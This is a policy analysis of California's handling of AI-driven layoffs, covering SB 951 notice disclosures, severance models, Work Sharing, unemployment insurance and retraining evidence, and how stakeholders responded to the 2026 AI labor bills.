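Under SB 951, the employer makes the first judgment. It knows the most about the layoff, but it also benefits most from an answer in its favor. EDD could decide instead, but its staff would have to study each company's finances and software within the 60 days. Workers can challenge an employer in court, but usually too late to improve the data.

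The April bill allowed outside complaints, and employers objected that every speculative news story would lead to claims against them. A better use of outside evidence, such as a company's statements to investors, is to help the Labor Commissioner choose which notices to examine.

The form could also depend less on opinion by asking what the laid-off workers did and who or what will do that work after they leave, rather than whether AI caused the layoff. Managers should have those facts when they approve the cuts. The form could list answers such as remaining staff, a contractor, software or nobody, and ask for a rough share of each. If every employer had to answer, including those that had lost a client or closed a factory, a company would gain less by choosing its words carefully. SB 951 requires a description of the automated work only after the employer has decided that AI was a substantial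 cause.

### Public notices and confidential reports

Workers losing their jobs must receive a notice, and publishing it helps unions, reporters and local training providers reach them. Publication also lets outsiders compare what a company tells its workers with what it tells its shareholders.

The case for keeping technical details secret is stronger. Employers argued that naming the AI's developer and explaining how the AI was used, as the April bill required, could expose trade secrets, vendor relationships and product plans. Researchers might still want to know whether one product caused many layoffs, and employers could give them that information in confidential reports that competitors wouldn't see.

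A sensible rule would keep the number of layoffs, the occupations and the type of technology public, and have employers report product names and hiring plans only to EDD. The Legislature would probably need to explicitly exempt those confidential details from the Public Records Act, or employers would have little reason to trust that they would stay private. EDD should then publish totals by industry and region, leaving out any figure small enough to identify a company. Complete secrecy would go too far, because nobody outside EDD could check the quality of the reports.

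### Penalties and audits

The civil penalty of up to $500 a day is small for a large employer. An employer that pays 60 representatives $200 a day each spends $12,000 on their wages every working day, and the maximum penalty is about 4 percent of that. Back pay is the main deterrent, but it compensates workers for notice they didn't receive, so it is poorly suited to cases where the only fault is an incomplete AI section.

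New York legislators are considering a much tougher bill, the "automation displacement protection act." Willful violations could cost up to $10,000 a day, and an employer could lose state grants, loans and tax incentives for five years, according to National Law Review. The bill would also give displaced workers a 90-day transition period with pay or retraining. Employers would take penalties that large seriously, but the penalties would also make it very expensive to admit that technology caused a layoff, so the state would need some way to catch employers that falsely deny it.

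A modest fixed penalty for omitting or falsifying the AI information would be more useful for California, with a chance to correct honest mistakes first. It would also settle what an employer owes for a notice that is on time but lacks the disclosures. The April bill let courts reduce a penalty if the employer had investigated reasonably and in good faith. That defense is worth reviving because layoffs often have several causes.

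Audits would do more than higher fines to improve the data. The Labor Commissioner can already examine an employer's books and records. Her office could pick some notices at random each year, including ones that don't mention AI, and compare them with the employer's internal request to cut jobs, recent software contracts and statements to investors. Auditing only the employers that report AI would penalize them for being honest.

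An audit program need not be expensive. The state's Department of Industrial Relations expected to spend more than $300,000 a year enforcing the May version of SB 951, which included duties that the final law dropped. A small audit program would leave some uncertainty. For example, if 40 randomly chosen notices out of 160 all proved accurate, as many as one in 15 of the full set could still be wrong. Even so, the state would know far more about its notices than anyone knows about New York's 160 unchecked boxes.

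## Judging proposals on severance, reduced hours and retraining

As of December 6, the labor agency had not published its advice on worker support, so the models below are examples of the policies it had to review, not its recommendations. They differ mainly in who pays and in whether payments depend on years worked, hours lost or weeks unemployed.

### Severance laws in New Jersey and Maine

California doesn't require private employers to pay severance. A laid-off worker is entitled to final wages and unused vacation pay, plus back pay if the employer violated Cal-WARN, but anything more depends on a contract or company policy. Only Maine and New Jersey require severance in closures and mass layoffs, according to National Law Review's *State of Employment Law* (2025).

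New Jersey requires severance of one week's pay for each full year of service when an employer with 100 or more employees lays off at least 50 people in the state. Employers must also give 90 days' notice, and any that fail to do so owe each worker four more weeks of pay, according to Jones Day's *New Jersey WARN Act Amendments* (2023). If a union contract or company plan provides more severance than the statute, the worker gets the larger amount.

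Workers in New Jersey can't waive this severance without approval from a court or the state's labor commissioner. Employers often give severance in return for a promise not to sue, so in New Jersey they have to offer something beyond the statutory amount to get that promise.

Maine also requires a week of severance pay for each year worked, with credit for partial years, but the Maine Legislature's *Severance pay due to closing, substantial shutdown or relocation* covers fewer people. The facility must have employed at least 100 people in the past year, and a worker needs three years of continuous service. A mass layoff counts only if it affects at least 500 employees, or at least 50 if they make up 33 percent or more of the staff.

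The company in the earlier example, which has 300 people at one site and replaces 60 of them with AI, would owe severance in New Jersey but not in Maine. If those 60 earned $1,000 a week and had worked there for an average of five years, New Jersey's formula would cost the company $300,000. Extending Cal-WARN's notice period by 30 days for the same workers would cost $252,000.

Severance helps people pay their bills, but there is less reason to expect it to lead to better jobs. The economists David Card, Raj Chetty and Andrea Weber studied Austria, where workers with at least three years at a firm qualified for two months' pay. Workers who barely qualified found work 8 to 12 percent more slowly over the first 20 weeks than those who narrowly missed the three-year cutoff, and their next jobs paid no better.

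A formula based on tenure also does little for young workers, who show the clearest signs of harm from AI so far. A 24-year-old who loses a $1,000-a-week job after one year would get $1,000. A minimum of four weeks' pay would help more, but severance can't help graduates who were never hired.

### The federal limit on state severance laws

A California severance law would have to avoid conflict with the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA). This federal law regulates employers' benefit plans and overrides state laws that "relate to any employee benefit plan." Severance can be part of such a plan, so employers can argue that states cannot require it.

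The main precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Fort Halifax Packing Co., Inc. v. Coyne* (1987), about a Maine poultry plant that closed in 1981. Under an earlier version of Maine's severance law, 93 workers qualified for payments of $490 to $11,500, totaling about $256,600. The company argued that ERISA blocked any state law covering a type of benefit listed in ERISA.

The Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. It reasoned that Congress had overridden state laws on benefit plans, not state laws on benefits themselves. An employer running a plan has to keep deciding who qualifies, calculating payments and managing the money, and Congress wanted companies to be able to do this under one set of national rules. Maine's law required the employer to "do little more than write a check," because it called for only one round of payments after a single event.

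But the Court warned that a state couldn't save a law requiring regular benefits by calling them one-time lump sums. A state also can't dictate what an existing plan pays.

The ERISA Industry Committee, which represents large employers, challenged New Jersey's severance law in *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2020). It argued that the law requires an ongoing administrative program, which states may not demand under *Fort Halifax*. The argument has some force, because a large company may have several mass layoffs over the years but can close a plant only once. In April 2023 a federal judge ruled that the group lacked standing. The judge didn't decide the ERISA question, so an employer could still raise it, as National Law Review noted. The ERISA Industry Committee (2023) complained that the ruling left New Jersey employers in a difficult position.

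California's safest design would therefore be close to Maine's, with a single fixed payment to everyone who loses a job in a large layoff. Monthly payments or extended health coverage would look more like a plan, as would requiring the employer to decide whether AI caused each worker's job loss.

A low trigger would also add legal risk. If a company owed severance whenever it laid off 25 people within 12 months, it might be paying someone every few weeks and would need a permanent system for doing so. Legislators could avoid this by requiring notice at 25 layoffs but keeping the severance trigger at 50.

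The state could instead tax employers and make the payments itself. Employers would not have to run a plan, but companies that never laid anyone off would share the cost.

### Stock as a safety net

Stock is a poor substitute for cash severance because its value can fall just when the worker needs it. Employees of a failing company can lose their jobs and savings together. In bankruptcy, shareholders are paid last, while employees' claims for recent wages and severance have priority over most other unsecured debts, up to $17,150 a person.

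The usual terms of stock grants cause further problems. Suppose an employee receives $60,000 in shares that vest over four years, so that a quarter become hers each year. If the company lays her off after two years, she would normally keep half, worth $30,000 at the original price. If the price has fallen by 60 percent, she has $12,000. At a private company, she may not be able to sell the shares. Employees with stock options often have only 90 days after leaving to buy the shares, which takes cash they may need for rent.

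A company that replaces people with software may be doing well, and its shares could rise after the layoff. Former employees who held stock would then share in the gains from automation. That is a reasonable goal, and paragraph 10 of the order pursues a similar one through employee ownership, but most workers in low-paid jobs have no stock.

A useful proposal on equity would speed up vesting for laid-off workers and give them at least a year to exercise their options. It should grant these rights in addition to cash severance and bar employers from counting shares toward that severance.

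### Union contracts on new technology

Some unions have negotiated severance pay for workers displaced by automation. The Culinary Union, which represents casino and hotel workers in Las Vegas, won contracts in 2023 that pay $2,000 for each year of service to workers who lose their jobs to technology or AI. Workers can also try to move to another department.

The flat rate favors lower-paid staff. A housekeeper who earns $1,000 a week and has worked there for ten years would get $20,000, twice what she would get under New Jersey's formula. Under the contract, someone must show that technology caused the job loss, but the union can take a dispute to arbitration. Non-union workers would have to argue their case to their employer or go to court.

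In an older California example, the longshore workers' union gave West Coast shipping companies more freedom to mechanize the docks in 1960. In return, the companies agreed to pay about $29 million over five and a half years to fund early retirement and protect the wages of the remaining workers. The companies made the payments before most of the job losses and before the new equipment had produced its savings. That timing is worth copying, because a union has little to bargain with once the machines are in place.

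Only about 6 percent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, so union contracts alone can't protect most of the people at risk. The state could set a legal minimum for everyone else. In *Fort Halifax*, the U.S. Supreme Court also rejected the company's claim that a severance law interferes with collective bargaining, reasoning that unions and employers always negotiate with state law already in place.

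### Sweden and Germany

Sweden's job security councils are one of the best-known foreign models. Unions and employers run them jointly, and covered companies contribute roughly 0.3 percent of payroll. When a company announces layoffs, affected workers get an adviser who helps with applications, training and sometimes starting a business. This help often begins during the notice period, while workers are still employed.

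For an employee earning $2,000 a week, a 0.3 percent contribution would be $6 a week, or $312 a year. Because every covered company pays, workers still get help if their own employer goes bankrupt. California already collects a tax for its Employment Training Panel, which funds job training, but the tax is at most $7 per employee a year.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development found in 2015 that displaced workers in Sweden returned to work at some of the highest rates among its member countries. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the councils. Swedish workers also have long notice periods and access to public training, and people with steady work histories tend to find new jobs quickly anyway.

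In Germany, an employer with more than 20 employees must negotiate with its works council, a body elected by the staff, before making major cuts. The two sides draw up a "social plan" to compensate the workers. If they can't agree, a conciliation board can impose one, taking into account what the company can afford. If a company is only cutting staff, the duty depends on how many people it dismisses. Laying off 60 people at a site of 300 would be enough to trigger it.

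German law sets no fixed amount for a social plan, but half a month's pay per year of service is a common benchmark. For a ten-year employee on $2,000 a week, that is about $43,300, more than twice New Jersey's $20,000. Some plans also move workers to a "transfer company" for up to a year. They train and look for work there while the public employment agency replaces 60 percent of their lost take-home pay, or 67 percent if they have children. There is little evidence that transfer companies get people into jobs faster, so the payments are the stronger part of the model.

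California has no works councils and few agreements that cover a whole industry, so it couldn't adopt either system unchanged. Early advice would be the easiest part to copy. Cal-WARN notices already go to local workforce boards, and the state could fund those boards to assign every affected worker an adviser within a week or two. A tax-funded service would also be less vulnerable to a challenge under ERISA than a law requiring employers to join a private benefit fund.

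### How Work Sharing pays

To use Work Sharing, an employer must cut hours and wages by 10 to 60 percent. The cut must affect at least two employees and at least 10 percent of the staff or of a department, according to EDD. Health and retirement benefits generally have to continue. Each plan lasts a year, and the employer can apply to renew it. Temporary, seasonal and leased workers don't qualify, as EDD's *Work Sharing Information for Employers FAQs* explains.

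California's *Unemployment Insurance Code* sets the weekly payment:

> percentage cut in wages, rounded to the nearest 5 percent × the worker's full weekly unemployment benefit

The full benefit ranges from $40 to $450. In EDD's example, an employer with 25 employees, each earning $1,000 a week, needs to cut its wage bill by a fifth. It could lay off five employees or move all 25 to a four-day week. On the shorter week, each person receives $800 in wages and $90 in benefits, a total of $890.

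The employer saves $5,000 a week in wages whether it lays off five workers or puts 25 on Work Sharing. If all five laid-off workers claim benefits, the unemployment fund also pays the same amount either way: $2,250 a week, for five full benefits of $450 or 25 partial benefits of $90. If only 58 percent claim, as in the six AI-attributed layoffs that Hyman and colleagues examined, the layoffs would cost the fund about $1,300 a week. Work Sharing can therefore cost the state more than layoffs, even though it saves jobs.

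### Why so few employers use it

The order includes no enrollment figure for Work Sharing. A credible workplan would start with the number of employers and workers now taking part, because without that baseline nobody could tell whether the plan had worked. It would then compare participation with the number of layoffs and set a target.

Many employers don't know that work-sharing programs exist. When researchers tested outreach in Iowa and Oregon for the U.S. Department of Labor, it raised employers' awareness of the program and somewhat increased its use. Paperwork is probably a smaller obstacle in California than it used to be. The state moved applications online during the pandemic and made the change permanent in 2022, according to CalChamber's *Work Sharing Program*. Employers have also been able to file appeals online since July 1, according to EDD's *Employers Can Now Manage Work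 Sharing Program Appeals Online* (2026).

Cost is another reason, because an employer that keeps 25 people on shorter weeks has to maintain benefits for all of them. If health coverage costs $150 a week per person, keeping the five workers it would otherwise lay off costs $750 a week, or 15 percent of the wages saved. Shorter hours also reduce the pay of the most productive employees, who may leave for full-time jobs elsewhere. The state could offset the cost of benefits by subsidizing health coverage for a limited time. Advertising alone wouldn't reduce that cost.

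### A slump or a permanent loss of work

EDD describes Work Sharing as a way to avoid layoffs during "temporary slowdowns." An employer whose orders fall for six months can keep its trained workers on reduced hours and return them to full hours when business recovers. Full hours may not come back if software has taken over half the work.

Suppose an AI system permanently halves the work of 120 customer service representatives who earn $1,000 a week. The company could cut everyone's hours by 50 percent, and each person would get $500 in wages and $225 in benefits a week. After 52 weeks, each would have received $11,700 in benefits, the maximum on a regular unemployment claim. The company would still have twice as many representatives as it needed, and the representatives would have spent a year on lower pay, possibly without looking for other work.

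Research from Italy supports this concern. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais found that the country's subsidies for shorter hours saved many jobs in the short term. But less productive firms were more likely to use them, and in a lasting downturn the subsidies kept workers from moving to stronger companies.

Work Sharing could still help with a permanent loss of tasks if people are leaving anyway. If five representatives quit or retire each month and the company doesn't replace them, after six months 90 people share the work of 60, and the cut in hours shrinks from 50 percent to 33 percent. EDD would round that to 35 percent, and each representative would receive about $824 a week. After a year, the remaining 60 people are back on full hours without any layoffs.

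The labor agency could state in its workplan whether EDD will approve plans of this kind. The workplan should require employers to show how they will return workers to full hours, and to give them time for training on the days they don't work. Renewing a plan without a schedule for restoring full hours would mostly postpone layoffs at public expense.

### California's unemployment insurance debt

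Any plan to pay more through unemployment insurance has to deal with the program's debt. California owed the federal government about $21 billion in early 2026, according to Thomas & Company's *Industry News & Updates* (2026). The U.S. Department of Labor was starting a review of the program because of the debt and concerns about fraud, payment errors and slow processing.

While the loan remains unpaid, a federal payroll tax on the state's employers generally rises by $21 per employee each year. The extra charge for 2025 was $84 per employee. Employers pay it whether or not they lay anyone off, so it doesn't give them a reason to cut hours instead.

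California's unemployment insurance tax is too small for the benefits it supports. Employers pay it only on the first $7,000 of each worker's annual wages, at a top rate of 6.2 percent, or $434 a year. At that rate, it takes 27 years of contributions to cover one worker's maximum claim of $11,700. A company pays no more tax on an engineer's $200,000 salary than a restaurant with the same tax rate pays on a cook's wages.

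An extra $100 a week in benefits would cost about $900 million a year, assuming about 50,000 high-exposure claims a month and 15 weeks of benefits for each. A proposal to raise the $450 weekly maximum should therefore also raise the taxable wage limit. A broader tax base would help even if benefits stayed the same.

### A ten-year employee on $2,000 a week

This example uses an employee who has worked at a California company for ten years and earns $2,000 a week. The severance figures show what she would receive if California adopted New Jersey's formula. All amounts are before tax and leave out the unpaid first week of an unemployment claim.

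| | Calculation | Total over 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Full wages | $2,000 × 26 | $52,000 |
| 20 percent cut in hours with Work Sharing | ($1,600 + $90) × 26 | $43,940 |
| New Jersey's severance formula | $2,000 × 10 years | $20,000 |
| Same formula, if the employer gave less than 90 days' notice | $20,000 + 4 weeks' pay | $28,000 |
| Ordinary unemployment benefits | $450 × 26 | $11,700 |

Work Sharing leaves her best off because she keeps most of her wages. The benefit replaces only $90 of the $400 she loses each week, or 22.5 percent. Someone earning $1,000 a week would recover 45 percent of their loss, because the $450 maximum is a larger share of a lower wage. Without an approved plan, she would receive nothing, because her remaining wages of $1,600 would be too high under the ordinary rules for partial unemployment.

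If she loses the job, the best form of help depends on how long she is out of work. Severance of $20,000 more than covers the $10,000 in wages she loses in five weeks, but only a third of the $60,000 she loses in 30 weeks. Unemployment benefits continue while she looks for work, up to the limit, but at less than a quarter of her former pay. California generally lets people collect both, which would give her $31,700 over 26 weeks.

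Kaymak finds that workers in exposed occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, which is a reason to improve unemployment benefits before requiring severance. Higher benefits would also help people who had worked only a short time for their employer or whose employer went bankrupt. The advantage of severance is that the company making the cuts pays for it, which gives the company a reason to consider alternatives such as retraining.

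### Subsidized jobs and service programs

CalWORKs provides cash aid and job services to low-income families with children. JobsNOW is a San Francisco program that pays employers part of the wages of people they hire through it. Both can give someone recent experience and a reference, but they mainly serve people with much lower incomes than a laid-off software developer.

In 2020, the research group MDRC reviewed randomized trials of 13 subsidized employment programs, including ones in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Nearly all raised employment at first, because the programs supplied the jobs. In many, the effect faded after the subsidy ended, though some produced lasting gains. Subsidized work is therefore a reasonable way to provide income in a weak labor market, but a less reliable route into a permanent job.

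The state would get better value from hiring subsidies for displaced workers by reserving them for people who have been out of work for about six months. Many people find jobs sooner without help, so earlier subsidies would pay employers for hires they were going to make anyway. The subsidy should also require a real vacancy, because otherwise a company could lay off staff and replace them with subsidized workers.

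The California Service Corps combines several state programs that pay members a modest allowance for work such as tutoring, disaster response and climate projects. Evidence on whether service helps displaced workers is weak. A long-running study of AmeriCorps, the federal program that supports much of this work, found that former members were more involved in their communities and more likely to enter public service careers than similar people who had not joined. But most of the members studied were young volunteers at the start of their working lives.

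A service program could suit a recent graduate who needs experience, or an older worker considering teaching or health care, but it wouldn't support a family that had relied on $2,000 a week. If the labor agency expands these programs for the long-term unemployed, it should record what participants are doing and earning a year after they leave, because it can't tell from the number of volunteers whether they found jobs.

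### What retraining achieves

In the largest randomized test of the federal job training system, researchers assigned people in 28 local areas to basic services alone, basic services plus one-on-one help from staff, or both of these plus access to training funds. Over 30 months, the one-on-one help raised earnings by 7 to 20 percent, depending on the data used. Adding access to training funds produced no further gain in that period.

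The test made any benefit from training hard to detect. Many people without access to the funds found courses elsewhere, so the groups being compared differed only modestly in how much training they received. Students also earn less while they study, and 30 months may be too short to make up for it. Even so, the result is a strong argument for hiring more advisers before paying for more courses.

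How much retraining raises earnings depends heavily on the subject. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan studied displaced workers in Washington State who enrolled in community colleges. A year of technical, math or science courses raised long-term earnings by about 14 percent for men and 29 percent for women, while other courses raised them very little. The researchers compared people who had chosen to study with people who hadn't, so some of the difference may reflect motivation. The students were also training for the job market of the 1990s.

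A study of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for workers who lost jobs to foreign competition, came closer to a randomized trial. Some government investigators were more willing than others to approve a group's application, so similar workers got different decisions by luck. The economist Benjamin Hyman found that approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though their advantage in yearly earnings had disappeared by the end of the decade. The program combined training with extended income support, so the gain can't be credited to training alone.

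Programs built around particular employers have done best. In several randomized trials of training for fields such as health care and information technology, participants' earnings rose by 12 to 34 percent. These programs screened applicants, taught skills that local employers had asked for and helped people find jobs. Most participants had earned low wages, so a similar course might do much less for someone who used to make $104,000 a year. Some of the programs trained people for entry-level technology jobs, and AI may since have reduced demand for those workers.

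Workforce Pell grants, which became available in July 2026, extend federal student aid to courses of 8 to 15 weeks. Governors approve the programs, and at least 70 percent of students must complete the course and 70 percent must find jobs. The grants are too new to have results. In an earlier federal experiment, offering Pell grants for short courses raised enrollment by about 15 percentage points and completion by about 9, but the extra certificates are useful only if employers value them.

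Laid-off professionals could easily miss out on these grants. People with a bachelor's degree can qualify, but the aid formula normally uses income from two years earlier, so the ten-year employee would appear to be earning $104,000. A college's financial aid office can adjust the figure after a job loss. One inexpensive recommendation under paragraph 3(d) would be for EDD to send claimants a standard letter for requesting that adjustment.

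The labor agency could also consider wage insurance, which helps people who take a lower-paid job. The federal Trade Adjustment Assistance program offered workers aged 50 and older half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. If the employee in the example took a job at $1,500 a week, a similar program would pay her $250 a week for 40 weeks, at which point she would reach the $10,000 cap. The federal program excluded jobs paying more than $50,000 a year, so California would need a higher wage limit to include her.

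## How employers, unions and legislators responded, and what happens next

Searches up to December 6 found no response from any union, business group or legislator to the proposals that the labor agency was due to give Newsom in November. Outsiders haven't seen those proposals, which makes them hard to comment on. These groups have taken public positions on the May order and, in much more detail, on the bills Newsom signed in September.

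Within about a day of the November 18 AI safety report, several policy groups had praised it and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised quick legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). None of the comments the article quotes is about layoffs, severance or retraining, though readers could mistake them for reactions to the jobs proposals.

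### Studies in May

Newsom offered unions studies in May, after they had asked him for laws. In February, the California Federation of Labor Unions wanted limits on managers' use of predictive AI, advance notice of AI-related job cuts and curbs on workplace surveillance, according to the Mountain View Voice. Lorena Gonzalez, the federation's president, linked these demands to Newsom's expected presidential run. She doubted that union members would "walk precincts for somebody who won't engage working class voters" on threats to their jobs.

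The order addressed only one of those three demands, layoff notice, and called only for advice on it. It also added a review of collective bargaining. An early Bloomberg Government article, *Newsom Targets AI Job Displacement in Seeking Agency Proposals* (2026), named severance pay and union contracts as possible subjects for recommendations, but the order guaranteed workers neither.

Employers had little reason to fight an order that gave them no new duties. Most of the immediate commentary came from law firms explaining it to clients. Business groups later used it in the debate over SB 951, arguing that the Legislature should not act before the labor agency finished its review of Cal-WARN. That argument was reasonable in the summer, since the agency might have found a better design. It looks weaker now because legislators who had waited for the review would still have had no public recommendations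 in early December.

### What labor won and lost in September

Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills on the unions' list and vetoed two, according to Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. CalMatters published an earlier version, *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026), while he still had bills to decide. "Most" is right as a count of bills, but "only some" better describes how much the unions got of what they originally wanted, because legislators had weakened SB 951 before it reached Newsom.

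The table covers the main workplace bills of 2026, including some that were not on the unions' list.

| Bill | Outcome | What it does or would have done |
|---|---|---|
| SB 951 | Signed September 30 | Adds AI disclosures to layoff notices |
| SB 947 | Signed September 30 | Bars employers from relying only on AI to fire or discipline workers |
| AB 1883 | Signed September 30 | Bars AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions or collects their neural data |
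| AB 1331 | Signed September 30 | Bars surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms |
| AB 1979 | Signed September 30 | Keeps licensed health professionals in charge of clinical decisions |
| SB 928 | Signed earlier in September | Prohibits replacing California State University faculty with AI |
| AB 2148 | Signed earlier in September | Requires public school employees and contractors to be people |
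| Two health care bills | Vetoed | Would have added protections for health care workers |
| AB 2027 | Held in committee, May 14 | Would have set rules on AI and workers' data |
| AB 2545 | Held in committee, August 13 | Would have studied gaps in data on AI and work |

The strongest job protections went to people who teach in public institutions. SB 928 and AB 2148 prohibit public employers from giving certain jobs to AI. A private employer can still replace almost its whole customer service department with AI, as long as it gives any required notice.

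Gonzalez welcomed the signings but said unions still had work to do, "especially to regulate AI in healthcare." Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, called it "a historic day in California," although both vetoed bills concerned health care. A spokesperson for the AFL-CIO, the national union federation, told Johnson it was too soon to discuss endorsing Newsom for president.

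### Newsom's reasons

Newsom's 2025 veto of an earlier version, SB 7, is the best guide to his thinking on SB 947. He said he shared the concern about unregulated AI decisions but that the bill put "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools," according to HR Dive. He also worried that employers would lose a way to reward good performance, and he expected the state's privacy agency to address some of the same problems through regulation.

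SB 7 would have made employers notify workers before using automated decision systems. SB 947 is narrower. Its requirements for human review, notice and access to data apply when an employer relies primarily on such a system for discipline or dismissal, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). A company that uses software to arrange shifts therefore has much less to do than it would have under SB 7. The change addresses Newsom's main objection, which probably helps explain why he signed SB 947.

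Newsom's general reason for the September 30 bills was that AI should "expand opportunity" and not "come at the expense of workers and families." He attached separate signing messages to the two surveillance bills, AB 1331 and AB 1883 (Governor of California). A governor can use such a message to tell an agency how to carry out a law or to ask legislators for a follow-up bill (Micheli 2025, *2025 Session Governor Bill Signing Messages*). The messages are not binding, but an employer that uses monitoring software should read both.

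Veto messages have a firmer basis because the state constitution provides for them. Newsom's objections to the two health care bills should be in his veto messages. Johnson's count of the vetoes alone doesn't show whether Newsom opposed the bills' goals, cost or wording, so inferring his view of the jobs proposals from the vetoes would be risky.

### The business case

Opposition to SB 951 reached well beyond technology companies. The California Assembly analysis of the bill describes a broad coalition of business groups that included the California Chamber of Commerce, and the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists the association as opposing the bill through a coalition. RCRC's *Bill of the Week* (2026) describes a more limited demand from rural counties, which opposed the bill unless legislators removed public agencies from it. Legislators made that change.

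SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, objected to the 90-day notice period and to worker protections that went beyond existing layoff-notice law. It also commented on AB 1898, a bill that would require advance and continuing notice when employers use AI to monitor workers or make decisions about them. SHRM said it supports transparency but wants rules that are "flexible, clearly defined, and focused on high-impact applications." It argued that employers may otherwise put off adopting useful technology because compliance is too difficult.

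Cost was a serious objection to the April version of SB 951, but it has little force against the final law because legislators dropped the 90-day notice period and the lower trigger. The objection would apply again if the labor agency proposed reviving either one.

The "substantial part" test addressed employers' complaint that AI is rarely the sole cause of a layoff, but causation is still a problem because a company acting in good faith could reach a different figure than a court would.

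The argument about investment is stronger than it first appears. Suppose one company moves 60 jobs from Fresno to Nevada and another replaces 60 workers in Fresno with software. All 120 workers need new jobs, but only the second company has to put a statement about technology at the top of its notice and describe what the software will do. If the state wants businesses to modernize in California, it has some reason to avoid making automation look worse than moving jobs out of state.

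SB 951 by itself probably won't change many investment decisions, because adding a few paragraphs to a notice costs very little. Severance, longer notice or large fines that apply only to AI layoffs are much more likely to do so, because they could make it cheaper to move the work than to automate it. Applying the same rules to every large layoff avoids this problem but also raises costs for employers with no connection to AI.

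### Labor's case

Unions' best argument for notice is that the employer knows about the change first. A company chooses the software, tests it and decides which jobs to cut, often over several months. Workers can't plan for a decision they don't know about. A description of the tasks that the software will take over also helps them decide whether to look for the same kind of job elsewhere or retrain for a different one.

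Nicolle Pillion's experience illustrates the case for human control. She answers patients' calls at the health care company Kaiser Permanente, and she told Johnson that her hoarse voice had caused her trouble with technology that scores her empathy. A supervisor who knows her can take her voice into account, but nobody would have to if the company relied on the score alone to discipline her. The office of Senator McNerney, SB 947's author, said more generally that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans."

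Human review is a weak safeguard when reviewers are rushed. A manager who has to check 60 cases in an afternoon may approve whatever the software recommends. SB 947 is meant to prevent this by requiring reviewers to consider other evidence, but its effect will depend on how much time employers give them and whether anyone checks that they do it.

Unions got less on bargaining. Liz Shuler, president of the national AFL-CIO, called the new laws "an essential step forward" but said there was a long way to go before workers "have a say in how AI technology is developed and implemented," according to the California Federation of Labor Unions. With disclosure, workers learn about a decision after the company has made it. They could change the decision through bargaining, for example by arranging for people to move to another department before the software arrives.

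California can't simply order private companies to negotiate over AI, because federal law largely controls private-sector bargaining. It can set minimum standards for everyone, as it did with SB 947, and it has more freedom with public employers. The labor agency's unpublished bargaining review could help if it identifies contract terms that legislators could turn into minimum standards.

### What legislators were willing to pass

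Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes dropped the new rights in her original bill and ended the year with a disclosure rule and a study. This suggests she cared more about adding information to the existing notice system than about holding out for stronger rights.

Most legislators supported that smaller step, and SB 947 did almost as well as SB 951. It received 53 votes in the Assembly, according to Senator McNerney's office, and 29 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026). (McNerney's office gave the Senate total as 28.)

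Committees were a bigger obstacle than floor votes. AB 2027, the bill on workers' data, had 29 Democratic sponsors but still stopped in committee on May 14, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2027* (2026). The same day, the Senate Appropriations Committee removed the 90-day notice period from SB 951. Each house's Appropriations Committee sets aside bills that would cost the state significant money, then decides on them together in one hearing, usually with little explanation. A proposal from the labor agency that needs new staff or software would go through the same process.

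AB 2545, by Assemblymember Pilar Schiavo, got further. It would have created the California Artificial Intelligence Worker Impact Data Assessment Project within EDD. A panel of labor representatives, technology experts and employers would have studied the state's existing data systems and what they miss about AI's use and effects, according to the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *AB 2545* (2026). The bill passed the Assembly, but a Senate committee held it on August 13, according to CalMatters' *AB 2545* (2026). It expired with the legislative session on November 30.

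EDD can do much of this work without a new law. It already publishes the tracker, and SB 951 requires it to report on AI and hiring by 2028. But Schiavo's bill would have sent its findings on data gaps to the Legislature, while most of the order's reports go to the governor, who can keep them private. The bill would also have let unions and employers argue over the measures before the state relied on them. That is a good reason to revive it, perhaps combining the hiring study and the data review to save money.

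### What law firms told employers

Law firms advised employers to record the reasons for layoffs, list their AI tools and review their severance plans. These firms sell compliance advice, so they benefit when clients worry about future rules. Much of the advice is sound anyway, but the law requires only some of it.

| Advice | Status in December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Add AI disclosures to layoff notices | Required from January 1, 2027 | SB 951, when technology is a substantial cause |
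| Have a person review dismissals that rely primarily on AI | Required from July 1, 2027 | SB 947 |
| Keep records from automated employment decisions for four years | Already required | State civil rights rules in force since October 2025 |
| Record the reasons for each layoff | Prudent | The employer may have to defend what its notice says |
| Make an inventory of AI tools | Prudent | It is hard to follow SB 947 or AB 1883 without one |
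| Review severance plans | Prudent, but not urgent | California has no severance mandate |
| Budget for mandatory severance, 90 days' notice or lower thresholds | Prediction | No published recommendation calls for any of these |

By January 1, some larger businesses must also comply with the privacy regulations that Newsom mentioned in his 2025 veto. These require them to tell people about certain automated decisions, including some on hiring, firing and pay. Employers should check whether these rules cover them before building a separate process for SB 947, because they could use one inventory and one set of records for both.

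The inventory should be short enough to keep current. A list of every program with an AI feature, including spell checkers, wouldn't help much with either law. For each tool, the employer needs to know which decisions it affects, what worker data it uses, who can overrule it and, for the layoff notice, whether it is taking over anyone's tasks.

Some of the advice is out of date. In August, an attorney analysis published by Thomson Reuters (2026) described SB 951 as a separate law covering layoffs caused entirely by technology. An employer following that analysis now would leave out layoffs in which AI was one substantial cause among several.

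An employer with limited time should revise its notice template first, then find out whether any software influences discipline or dismissal. The state might require severance in the future, but employers can wait to change their severance plans. Even if a bill moves at the normal pace in 2027, they would have several months to prepare between its signing and its start date.

### Xavier Becerra and the order

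Becerra, a Democrat and former state attorney general, beat Republican Steve Hilton on November 3 (CalMatters, *Democrat Xavier Becerra coasts to victory over Republican Steve Hilton*, 2026). He takes office on January 4, 2027. In July, experts quoted by the Daily Bruin said the election could change the state's approach to AI (*California’s AI regulations could shift with November governor’s race, experts say*, 2026).

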